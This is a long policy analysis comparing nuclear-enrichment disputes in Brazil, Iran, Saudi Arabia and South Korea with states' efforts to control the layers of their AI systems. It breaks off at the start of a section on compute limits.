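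Even INB, Brazil's civilian fuel company, may not see inside the centrifuges it runs. The navy builds them and keeps the technology to itself, so INB is in much the same position as the host of a foreign supplier's sealed centrifuges, except that Brazil can build more of its own.

### How much fuel Brazil makes

Resende has grown much more slowly than planned. In 2009 INB expected the first stage to provide 115,000 SWU a year at a cost of $170 million, and to meet 60 percent of the needs of Brazil's two reactors, Angra 1 and Angra 2, by 2012.

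| Date | Cascades (groups of linked centrifuges) | Capacity per year | Share of fuel needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | Not published; output was 2,293 kg at 4% | About 5% of both reactors |
| 2014 | 4 | 17,000 SWU | – |
| August 2018 | 7 | 35,000 SWU | About 50% of Angra 1 |
| November 2022 | 10 | About 50,000 SWU | About 70% of Angra 1 |

The capacities come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Brazil adds centrifuges to its enrichment plant* (2018) and *Tenth centrifuge cascade is added at the Resende plant* (2022). Underfunding was one cause of the delay. In 2012, for example, INB asked for 70 million reais from the state budget and received 33 million. The navy also had trouble making the centrifuges.

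INB usually quotes the share of needs that the plant can meet for Angra 1, the smaller reactor. The 2012 figures allow an estimate for both reactors. Enriching 2,293 kilograms to 4 percent, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the tails, takes about 12,100 SWU. If that was 5 percent of the country's needs, the total was around 242,000 SWU a year, and today's plant could supply about a fifth of it. Other estimates are lower. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Push for Uranium Enrichment* says the plant can meet only 40 percent of Angra 1's needs, which would be about an eighth of both reactors' needs.

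Russia does much of the remaining enrichment. Rosatom has a five-year contract to supply enriched uranium for Angra and plans to bid again in 2027 (Ferrás Álvarez 2026, *Rusa Rosatom estará en licitación para suministrar uranio a Brasil*). INB chooses suppliers by international tender, taking the best price that meets its requirements. In 2025 Rosatom won another contract, worth about $40 million, to convert and enrich uranium from a Brazilian mine. The other bidders included a Chinese company, according to Rosatom's *Enriching Uranium and Culture*. In June 2026 the two sides agreed to increase this work by 25 percent (Petronotícias' *RÚSSIA ASSINA ACORDO PARA AUMENTAR PROCESSAMENTO DE URÂNIO DO BRASIL EM 25%*).

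Brazil also depends on foreign companies to convert the uranium it enriches at home. World Nuclear News' *INB signs contract with Internexco GmbH for conversion and enrichment of uranium* quotes INB as saying that conversion to hexafluoride is the only stage of the fuel cycle it does not perform. If foreign conversion stopped, the centrifuges at Resende would have nothing to enrich once stocks ran out. INB had hoped to open a conversion plant by the end of 2012.

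### What it cost

At the 2005 market price of about $100 per SWU, Brazil could import 50,000 SWU a year for $5 million. Even at twice that price, it would take 28 years of avoided imports to recover the $280 million that Brazil spent on the jet-nozzle plant alone.

INB now plans a second stage of at least thirty more cascades, at a cost of $1.3 billion according to The Rio Times. The company hopes to supply both reactors and a third, Angra 3, by about 2033. At the same rate of use, the three would need about 410,000 SWU a year, so the new stage would have to add about 360,000. It would cost around $3,600 per SWU of annual capacity, roughly three times what Urenco has invested per SWU in New Mexico. Thirty cascades like the present ones would add only 150,000 SWU, so the plan depends on much better centrifuges.

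Brazil may not need so much fuel. Construction of Angra 3 began in 1984 and is still unfinished. In October 2025, in slides for the lower house of Congress, the operator estimated that completing it would cost 23 billion reais and abandoning it 21 billion. Nuclear power provided only about 3 percent of Brazil's electricity in 2011, and dams more than 80 percent, so a fuel cut-off would do much less damage than a bad drought.

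The program has been a poor investment as insurance for the electricity supply, because a stockpile and the current tenders would cover most of the risk for less. The best economic argument for it is that it trained engineers who can build centrifuges, and that Brazil could expand enrichment faster than a country starting from nothing if the market ever failed.

Brazil's own centrifuges gave the navy a source of submarine fuel that it could not easily have bought, because suppliers' peaceful-use conditions make imported fuel unsuitable for a warship. The navy still has no nuclear submarine. In 2014 it expected one by 2025, but by 2019 the date had moved to 2028.

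President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defended the project in August 2026 while visiting the navy's enrichment site. He was campaigning for re-election and worried about American intervention in Brazil. He said Brazil needed the submarine to have its own technology and to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and he wanted other countries to know that Brazil had the strength to say no (RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026)).

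## Enrichment disputes today: Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Korea

Brazil refused an American fuel guarantee in the late 1970s and built its own centrifuges. Suppliers have since made more generous offers, most of them to Iran. Iran, Saudi Arabia and South Korea are now each negotiating with Washington over enrichment. They differ widely in their need for fuel, their relations with the United States and their records with inspectors, so they are a good test of whether supplying fuel can settle a state's demand for enrichment.

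### Why other states distrust Iran's program

In August 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden its centrifuge work for eighteen years. The agency's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and the UN Security Council ordered it to suspend enrichment in 2006. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders exposed another plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which Iran had admitted to the IAEA only days before. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to turn reactor-grade uranium into material for at least one bomb a year.

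The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated program of weapons-related research until 2003 and had continued some of the work afterward. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Inspectors later detected uranium traces at other undeclared sites in Iran, and on 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach.

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of this uranium, enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment. Turning 42 kilograms of it into material for one weapon takes about 80 separative work units, compared with about 5,000 when starting from natural uranium. In theory, Iran's plants could have done that further enrichment in less than a day.

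Building a weapon takes longer, and American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building one. Iran had started enriching to 60 percent days after sabotage at Natanz, during talks on reviving an earlier nuclear agreement, so it may have wanted leverage as much as a bomb. But it can't have wanted 60 percent enriched uranium for electricity, because no power station uses it.

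### Four offers of outside fuel

| Offer | What Iran would have received | What Iran would have given up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian joint venture, 2005–06 | A share in an enrichment plant in Russia, without access to the technology | Enrichment at home | Iran insisted on keeping some centrifuges |
| Six-power package, 2006 | A similar partnership, and a reserve of up to five years' fuel | Enrichment, before negotiations could start | Iran refused to suspend first |
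| Research-reactor swap, 2009–10 | 120 kg of reactor fuel | 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium | The sides disagreed about who should deliver first, and where |
| Regional consortium, 2025 | A share in a plant owned with its neighbors | A purely national program | The sides disagreed about the site, and then Israel attacked |

Russia had already agreed to fuel Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and take back the used fuel, so the joint venture would have added little to Iran's supply. It would have given Iran a stake in a foreign company but not the technology, much as Eurodif had. Russia delayed Bushehr's first fuel delivery in 2007, officially because Iran was late with its payments.

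The 2006 package from Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States came closest to testing whether Iran mainly feared a cut-off in its fuel supply. It offered five years of fuel for Bushehr, more than the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan now holds. But the test was imperfect, because Iran had to stop enriching before it could negotiate the details.

The swap is the only one of the four that began with Iran asking for fuel. The Tehran research reactor, which makes medical isotopes, was running out of its fuel, uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. Under the American plan, Iran would have sent about three-quarters of its low-enriched uranium to Russia for further enrichment, and France would have made it into fuel. Iranian negotiators accepted the outline, but politicians in Tehran attacked it. Iran then demanded a simultaneous exchange on its own soil, fearing that it would hand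 over the uranium and get nothing back.

In February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 percent itself. That May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded it to deposit the same 1,200 kilograms in Turkey. The United States rejected the arrangement because this was by then only about half of Iran's stock and Iran intended to keep enriching. The failed swap thus left Iran with a more dangerous capability than it had before it asked for fuel.

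In the 2025 talks, the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, reportedly proposed that Iran join a regional consortium and enrich at low levels until the consortium's plant was ready. Iran was willing to have partners but wanted the plant on Iranian soil. It had offered foreign companies a share in its program as early as 2005. The location mattered to both governments because whoever hosted the centrifuges would probably keep them if the partners quarreled. President Trump said on 2 June that he would allow no enrichment, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal two days later.

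### The 2015 agreement

The 2015 agreement, the only settlement that held for a while, let Iran keep enriching uranium. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride for fifteen years, and to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. It also shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and applied the Additional Protocol. In return, the six powers lifted sanctions.

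The permitted stock contained about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what one implosion weapon needs. The permitted centrifuges could produce perhaps 4,500 SWU a year, about 3 percent of what Bushehr needs. Iran therefore accepted a program that could neither quickly give it a weapon nor fuel its reactor. That is hard to explain as insurance against a fuel cut-off, so Iran was more likely protecting its claim to a right to enrich and its ability to expand once the limits expired.

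Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, even though Iran was complying, as the Arms Control Association (2026) notes. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Because the United States left first, the collapse is weak evidence of whether Iran would have kept to the limits. The American withdrawal also gave Iran a reason to distrust any new American guarantee.

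### The attacks and the stalled talks

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan on 22 June. The bombs severely damaged the sites, but inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium enriched to 60 percent was. In September, Britain, France and Germany used a clause of the 2015 agreement to restore UN sanctions, including the order to suspend enrichment. Iran, Russia and China deny that this was valid.

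The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that a ceasefire followed on 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, and that a sixty-day period for nuclear talks ended on 17 August without a deal.

The draft memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and offered to waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reports that Iran wanted a final agreement to recognize its right to enrich uranium and keep the enriched material.

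In November the two sides still disagreed about the uranium stockpile. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi called keeping it in Iran a red line but thought "a fair solution" was possible, while Trump said Iran would not make a deal he could accept (Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026)). In early December Araghchi said the United States could earn Iran's trust by meeting its seven demands or by taking steps that would allow talks on them.

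Dilution might satisfy both governments on the stockpile. If all 440 kilograms survived, diluting it to 3.67 percent with natural uranium would make about nine tonnes, less than half a year's fuel for a large reactor. The uranium would stay in Iran but be much further from weapon grade. But inspectors would first have to find it, and Israel says Trump promised to remove all of Iran's enriched material.

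The dispute over future enrichment looks harder to settle. Iran's mission in Vienna denied in December that the NPT or any other binding instrument caps enrichment at 3 percent, according to state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). The NPT contains no such cap, but the Security Council's order, if it is in force again, forbids Iran to enrich at all.

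Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) lists the issues as enrichment limits, the stockpile, the dismantling of sites and snap inspections. Fuel supply is no longer at the center of the talks. Russia already fuels Bushehr, so another promise of fuel would give Iran little it doesn't already have.

### Saudi Arabia refuses to renounce enrichment

Saudi Arabia has no power reactors but plans to build two of 1,400 megawatts each, which would need about 410,000 SWU of enrichment a year. The energy minister said in 2023 that the kingdom would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", partly for export, though an international survey had judged some of its uranium deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine.

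The United States spent years asking Saudi Arabia to renounce enrichment, as the UAE had done. The Saudis refused, and *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, calls this the main cause of delay. It argues that many countries regard enrichment as a matter of sovereignty and economics. Security is probably a motive too, since Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would get a bomb if Iran did.

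In 2023 the United States reportedly offered to run an enrichment plant on Saudi soil, according to Just Security. The agreement the two countries' energy ministers signed in July 2026 leaves that possibility open. After a two-year joint study, the two governments could agree in writing to enrichment of up to 5 percent. After a further study, the limit could rise to 20 percent. The United States would not share centrifuge designs, but an Associated Press report published by PBS had already quoted arms-control experts who feared the precedent.

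FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that the public text does not require sealed "black box" centrifuges. Two confidential letters may contain more detail. The Wall Street Journal has reported that if the study recommends against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich after ten years, alone or with another partner. If so, the study would affect when Saudi Arabia could enrich and with whose help, but would not rule out enrichment.

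Washington also dropped its demand for the Additional Protocol. Saudi officials had objected that it could give non-Muslims access to Islam's holy sites. Instead, IAEA inspectors will get extra access only to sites involved in the cooperation with the United States, so they may have no right to visit a suspected secret plant elsewhere. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, knows of no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken the NPT, but the kingdom accepted full safeguards only in 2024.

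American officials have described the deal inconsistently. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in November 2025 that it involved "no enrichment", though Arms Control Today found it unclear which document he meant. The day after the signing, Trump also promised no enrichment and made the deal conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel (India's World). The signed text neither bans enrichment nor requires Saudi Arabia to join the Accords.

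The agreement should take effect in December 2026, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), but the Democratic Congress that takes over in January could obstruct it. The agreement would give Saudi Arabia a possible route to enrichment, but no centrifuges and no American promise to supply any.

### South Korea, an ally with 26 reactors

South Korea has the strongest energy case for enrichment of the three. Its 26 reactors provide about a third of its electricity, according to World Nuclear News' *US affirms support for Korean uranium enrichment*. Three use natural uranium, and the others need roughly 3.5 million SWU of enrichment a year. That is about four-fifths of what Urenco's plant in New Mexico produces, so a Korean plant could be large enough to operate economically.

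South Korea's government also wants to supply fuel for the reactors it exports. Russia's Rosatom likes to sell reactors with a lifetime of fuel, and a Korean company can't match that offer from its own plants. A fuel guarantee covering only domestic reactors would not meet this demand, though long-term contracts with Urenco or Orano might.

South Korea gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 1972 agreement with the United States. *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* (Davenport, 2025) explains that a new agreement in 2015 created a joint commission that could approve enrichment up to 20 percent. The commission approved none for the next ten years. The United States worried about proliferation and had concrete reasons to. South Korea had pursued a bomb in the 1970s, and in 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, some of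 it to 77 percent. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council.

In November 2025, after a summit between Trump and President Lee Jae Myung, the United States said it supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. It also approved Korean nuclear-powered submarines, which need a separate agreement because the existing one bars military use. Lee's security adviser said enrichment was for economic purposes only, according to Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025). But some South Koreans want a bomb to deter North Korea, and Lee's predecessor had suggested the country might need one.

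A year later, South Korea still had no agreed plan for enrichment. The Korean news outlet Newspim described the working-level talks in July 2026 as much slower than expected. Yonhap's *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (2026) reports that the two governments were still discussing changes to their nuclear agreement in September. Ji's *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (2026) reports that delays to South Korea's promised investment in the United States have also held up nuclear cooperation. The American consent South Korea wants for its fuel policy is thus now tied to a $350 billion trade and investment deal.

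The United States is meanwhile expanding its own enrichment plants. An American official told reporters in Seoul that the US government had invested about $3 billion in enrichment to supply reactors at home and abroad (Park (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). More American capacity would make South Korea's fuel supply more secure, but it would also leave South Korea reliant on the United States while it is trying to reduce its need for US consent.

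### Do suppliers treat like cases alike?

| | Iran | Saudi Arabia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy need | One power reactor, with Russian fuel | Two reactors planned | 26 reactors |
| Relations with the United States | At war in 2026 | Security partner | Treaty ally |
| Record with inspectors | Hidden plants; breaches found in 2005 and 2025 | No proven breach; no Additional Protocol | Secret experiments, disclosed in 2004; Additional Protocol in force |
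| American position in 2026 | Suspend enrichment for 15–20 years | Study enrichment, possibly with American technology | Support enrichment in principle, without American technology |

Supplied fuel has not ended the demand for enrichment in any of the three countries. Iran kept its program through decades of fuel offers, Saudi Arabia wants the option to enrich before it has a reactor, and South Korea has sought consent to enrich while its reactors received fuel normally. The UAE accepted imported fuel instead of enriching, but it had no enrichment program to give up.

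South Korea would get the best terms if American policy depended on energy need and openness to inspectors, but The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argues that the Saudi deal shows it does not. The criticism is fair on inspections and technology, because Washington may help Saudi Arabia enrich uranium without the Additional Protocol, while South Korea has accepted the protocol and will get no American centrifuges. The two countries' legal positions are closer than the editorial suggests, since both need further American approval and both have a possible route to 20 percent enrichment.

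Iran's record justifies stricter treatment than South Korea or Saudi Arabia receives. South Korea's secret experiments involved a fraction of a gram, and its government disclosed them, whereas Iran concealed whole plants. But that difference justifies tougher inspections in Iran more clearly than it justifies weak ones in Saudi Arabia. Weak inspections there are also hard to reconcile with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria, which the United States pushed for.

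The Saudi terms also make a settlement with Iran harder to reach. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other non-nuclear states do not face, and it can now ask why it should accept inspections that Washington has waived for its rival. It can also object to a fifteen-year suspension on the grounds that Saudi Arabia could be free to enrich several years sooner, even under the reported ten-year wait.

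## How much independence a state can buy in AI

Iran can build its own centrifuges, so suppliers could not end its enrichment program by refusing to sell. No state outside the United States and China has that much control over AI. Elsewhere, a "national" AI system usually runs on chips the country could not make, and it often uses a model that somebody else trained. A state can still buy control of some layers of the technology, though the cost differs greatly between layers.

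The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute and all fifty of the top-ranked models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Publicly owned computing is more spread out. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, counts AI supercomputers that governments own or part-own. In 2025 there were 85 in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, but only 8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa and 2 in South Asia.

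### Seven layers and how soon each would fail

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the French developer Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data center near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of power. If the loan covered the whole cost, the data center cost about $60,000 per chip, including the building. Woodward and Rogoyski estimated most of the other costs in the table. The count of data centers comes from Stanford HAI, as reported by MeriTalk. The energy cost assumes electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour.

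| Layer | What control means | Who holds it now | Rough cost | If a foreign supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Reliable power for the data center | Most governments, for a small cluster | $2 million a year for 1,024 chips | Imported power stops at once; imported fuel lasts as long as stocks |
| Chips | Making them, or at least owning them | American designers and Taiwanese factories | $30,000–50,000 each to buy | Installed chips keep running; expansion stops |
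| Data centers | Owning and operating the site and its software | The US has 5,427, over ten times any other country | $830 million for 44 megawatts, with chips | A foreign-run site can stop at once; a disconnected one lasts until it needs parts or updates |
| Data | Deciding who collects, stores and uses it | Governments by law, often foreign cloud companies in practice | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Records stored only abroad may be out of reach at once |
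| Weights | Holding a copy and the right to use it | US and Chinese developers; anyone, for open models | Nothing to download; hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading model | Access through an interface ends at once; a stored copy works but ages |
| Talent | People who can train, adapt and test models | The US attracts the most, though its lead is shrinking | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Foreign specialists leave over weeks or months |
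| Deployment | Choosing systems, setting terms and being able to replace them | Governments, within what vendors offer | A few million dollars per adapted model | Anything without a fallback stops at once |

Almost everything that would stop immediately is a service that a foreign company runs. Equipment and files that the state physically holds would fail slowly.

Energy is the layer most states can already control, at least on a small scale. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) modeled a national cluster of 1,024 chips in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. It would draw up to 2.35 megawatts including cooling, and in the UAE, evaporative cooling would use 34 million liters of water a year. The cluster would emit about 14,300 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Bangladesh, about 2,000 in Kenya, where the electricity is much cleaner, and about 400 in Sweden. A country that cared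 only about emissions would therefore often do better to rent computing abroad.

Chips are the hardest layer of AI for a state to control. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union uses about 20 percent of the world's microchips but makes 9 percent, mostly older types. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia chips. Switching to a rival such as AMD is possible but requires rewriting a lot of software.

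Many governments have tried to control data by requiring companies to keep it in the country or restricting its transfer abroad. Stanford HAI counts 77 such measures in East Asia and the Pacific and 71 in sub-Saharan Africa by 2024, but only 3 in North America. Singh and Sengupta point out that a law on where data is stored doesn't stop a foreign company from managing it.

Talent can shift within a few years. India used to lose more leading AI researchers and inventors than it gained, but Stanford HAI finds that this is now reversing. Governments also have considerable say over deployment. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) observes that America's partners decide how to configure AI systems and what rules apply to them, while the United States still controls the underlying chips, leading models and cloud services.

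### What vendors sell as sovereignty

Meinhardt and colleagues examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as "sovereign" AI, working from public announcements. They sort the cloud products into three tiers:

1. The American company owns and runs the cloud but limits where it processes data. Microsoft also lets customers keep their encryption keys elsewhere, so that it cannot read their files.
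2. A local company runs a cloud built on American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defense company Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and a joint venture called Bleu uses Microsoft's.
3. The cloud sits on the customer's own premises, cut off from the vendor's network and sometimes from the internet. The main buyers are defense and intelligence agencies.

The first tier protects a customer's data better than its access to the service. A customer that holds its own encryption keys can stop Microsoft from reading its files but cannot make Microsoft keep the servers running. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies that they might receive one. In the second tier, the operator answers to local law but still depends on the American vendor's software. Only the third tier is designed to keep working if the vendor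 suddenly withdraws, and Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are.

OpenAI offers governments still less control. By June 2026 it had partnerships with 18 countries, in which it adapts its models to local needs and sometimes helps build data centers to run them. Its partners cannot inspect or modify the models. OpenAI has also shelved a large data center project in Britain, which shows that a vendor can disrupt a national plan by changing its mind, even when no government orders it to.

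These products meet real needs by keeping government records in the country and giving some local developers their first access to AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have all given money to the institute that published the study, so hostility to the industry is unlikely to explain its conclusion that these companies' products can deepen dependence on them.

### Training a model and running one

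The most expensive form of control is the ability to train leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The estimate covers only the electricity and the share of the chips' working life that the run uses up. A state starting from nothing must first buy or rent all the chips, and it also needs researchers, who account for a quarter to a half of development costs.

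Matching an older model gets cheaper over time because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a newcomer would need only an eighth as much computing, even without better chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, though it would not catch up with the leaders that way.

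Running a model takes far less money than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who find that most of the economic value and nearly all the legal exposure come from running models, although most of the announced investment goes into training. But Singh and Sengupta warn that each update or connection to an outside service may bring back some foreign dependence, so a state needs people who can test and adapt its models for as long as it uses them.

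Singh and Sengupta also express a state's control over its models, M, as a formula:

M = min{1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC}

Here x is direct spending on models, a is how effectively the state spends it, and D and C are the state's control over data and compute, each from 0 to 1. θ sets how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. The last term is zero if the state lacks either one, which reflects a real problem, since one-sided programs often leave chips idle or data unused. But the formula also implies that a state with no compute of its own could gain almost full control by spending enough on models, which is wrong for a state that rents all its chips abroad.

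### What the Sovereign AI Index found

The best evidence on what states buy is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It lists projects outside the United States and China that serve declared national interests and receive substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. The April edition listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's creators. The August edition, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists 184.

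Ten countries account for about 90 percent of the disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds. These totals combine early plans with money already spent, so they indicate countries' ambitions better than their working capacity.

Fifty-nine percent of the projects involve infrastructure, 32 percent models and 9 percent data. Governments may prefer data centers because they are easy to buy and show to voters. The low share for data fits the UN scientific panel's view that local data is underfunded.

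More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a declared foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all the projects have declared American involvement. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no declared foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the two editions, but many of these probably still use imported chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term.

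Few programs are broad. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that 40 percent of the 67 countries in the index have a single project. Only a handful, including India, South Korea, Britain and Taiwan, have working programs in computing, models and data.

Most model projects adapt a foreign open-weight model. Of the 25 that say which one they use, 14 use Meta's Llama. Projects in six countries now use Chinese models, which were almost absent before 2025. Another 21 projects train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, partly because governments fear being cut off. All of these models are far behind the leading models, but they can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model trained from scratch, and the adapted version now translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's models.

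### Four programs with different aims

| | Main aim | Money | Chips | Models | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Services in Indian languages and computing for local developers | About $1.14 billion | 38,000 | Sarvam, BharatGen | All the chips, and much of the cloud |
| South Korea | Strong national models and control of many layers | $75 billion announced | Up to 1,536 to train one model | A.X K1 and others | Nvidia chips and some American cloud investment |
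| EU gigafactories | Computing power to train leading models | About €20 billion | About 100,000 planned per site | None yet | Chips |
| Kenya | Hosting data centers on geothermal power | – | From foreign partners | – | Platforms and hardware |

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, reports that India's 38,000 chips all came from American firms. India's strength is in models. The government-backed Sarvam is meant to serve all 22 of the country's official languages, and rural patients already use it to consult doctors through WhatsApp. In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 agreed to set up a large supercomputer in India, using Emirati money and chips from the American company Cerebras, and operating under Indian data rules. The deal gives India another source of money and a second chip designer but does not protect it against an American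 export ban.

South Korea chose five teams to build national models. The team led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch in about 73 days and published its 519 billion weights for anyone to use. The team used Nvidia chips, even though its members include a Korean chip designer. South Korea also makes much of the fast memory that AI chips need, so it has something its suppliers want.

The EU is mainly buying scale. Tanner and colleagues describe a plan for gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each, at a total cost of €20 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski put the number of sites at four or five, which would hold 400,000–500,000 chips in total. A single American data center, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity.

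Kenya offers clean power and a site, and foreign partners bring the technology. At Mistral's price, the 1,024-chip cluster that Syed and colleagues modeled would cost Kenya about $61 million. The University of Cape Town in South Africa has a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing center it will share with other African universities. At Mistral's price, the whole grant would buy 70 chips, barely enough to run one copy of the largest Chinese open model.

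### What $500 million would buy

Suppose a mid-sized state has $500 million to spend over four years. It could train a national model, or host an open model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on its own chips. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- Each chip costs $60,000 with its share of the building and draws 3.2 kilowatts, as at Mistral's data center.
- Electricity costs $100 per megawatt-hour, and the chips run at full power for four years.
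- For hosting, specialists cost $25 million a year and adapting a model to local needs costs $5 million, both within Woodward and Rogoyski's ranges.
- The state splits its budget as shown below.

| | National training run | Local hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | $300 million for 5,000 chips | $150 million for 2,500 chips |
| Electricity | $56 million | $28 million |
| Specialists, data and testing | $144 million | $100 million |
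| Ten adapted models | – | $50 million |
| Reserve for newer chips | – | $172 million |

The hosting plan could run 39 copies of Kimi K3, each on 64 chips. If each copy produced 20,000 tokens a second (a token is about three-quarters of a word), half a million officials could each get about 34,000 words in an eight-hour day. That is plenty for drafting and translation, though software that works on long tasks by itself would use this allowance much faster.

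The training plan would use more than three times as many chips as the Korean team, but only a twentieth as many as one gigafactory. The resulting model would probably be worse than a free Chinese model at most tasks. If costs kept growing 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year, a second run a year later would have to cost $1.2–1.75 billion to hold the same place relative to the leaders. The state could use the chips afterward to host models, but it would have no money left to replace them.

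The hosting plan also lets a state practice training. The Korean run took 1.8–2.7 million chip-hours, and half of the hosting cluster could repeat it in 60 to 90 days, or less if its chips were faster. For most states, hosting looks like the better use of the money, because they would get a good model immediately and could still learn to train their own. A full national run would make more sense if developers in both the United States and China stopped publishing weights, or if no open model could learn the country's language well enough.

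Under either plan, a foreign supplier could not easily switch off the installed chips or stored weights, but the state would still depend on foreign suppliers for its next generation of chips.

### Illusion or insurance

Tanner and colleagues call control of every layer of the AI stack "structurally infeasible" for almost any country. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes an "N-2 problem": if sovereignty means being able to produce the technology, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China have it.

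Some of the institutions that urge governments to accept interdependence have a financial interest in that advice. Brookings, which published the report by Tanner and colleagues, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, all of which gain when governments keep buying. But the purchases CNAS recorded also support the report's conclusion, and no program outside the two leading countries comes close to disproving it.

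Joshi and Belli accept that full independence is unattainable but think partial control is still worth having. Belli would judge a project by whether it helps a country make independent choices and reduces its reliance on a single provider. A national data center that ran only one vendor's software would fail that test, while a modest cluster with several stored models would pass.

The strongest argument for partial control is that it gives a state more time to respond if a supplier cuts it off. A state that relies on a foreign interface can lose its AI services within hours. A state that owns chips and has stored weights can keep its services running for years while it looks for another supplier, though they will fall behind. This also answers part of the argument from power, because a supplier has less leverage over a service it cannot switch off, although it keeps its leverage over future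 purchases.

The evidence on bargaining power is weaker. A national language model can help a country endure a cut-off from foreign AI, but it gives the country nothing to withhold in return. Joshi credits the UAE with leverage over the United States, but that leverage comes from its money and energy, and its Falcon models probably add little. The South Korean and Dutch governments have similar leverage because of South Korea's memory chips and the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML.

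## Whether national AI capability undermines limits on computing power

A state that owns its AI chips can keep using them when a foreign supplier objects. This protects its public services from a cut-off, but outsiders would also struggle to stop it from training a dangerous model. Many AI safety proposals depend on governments being able to prevent such training by controlling who has enough computing power to train the most capable systems. Supplier states therefore have to decide whether to help other countries build large clusters, the groups of linked chips that train and run AI models.

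### How the limits would work

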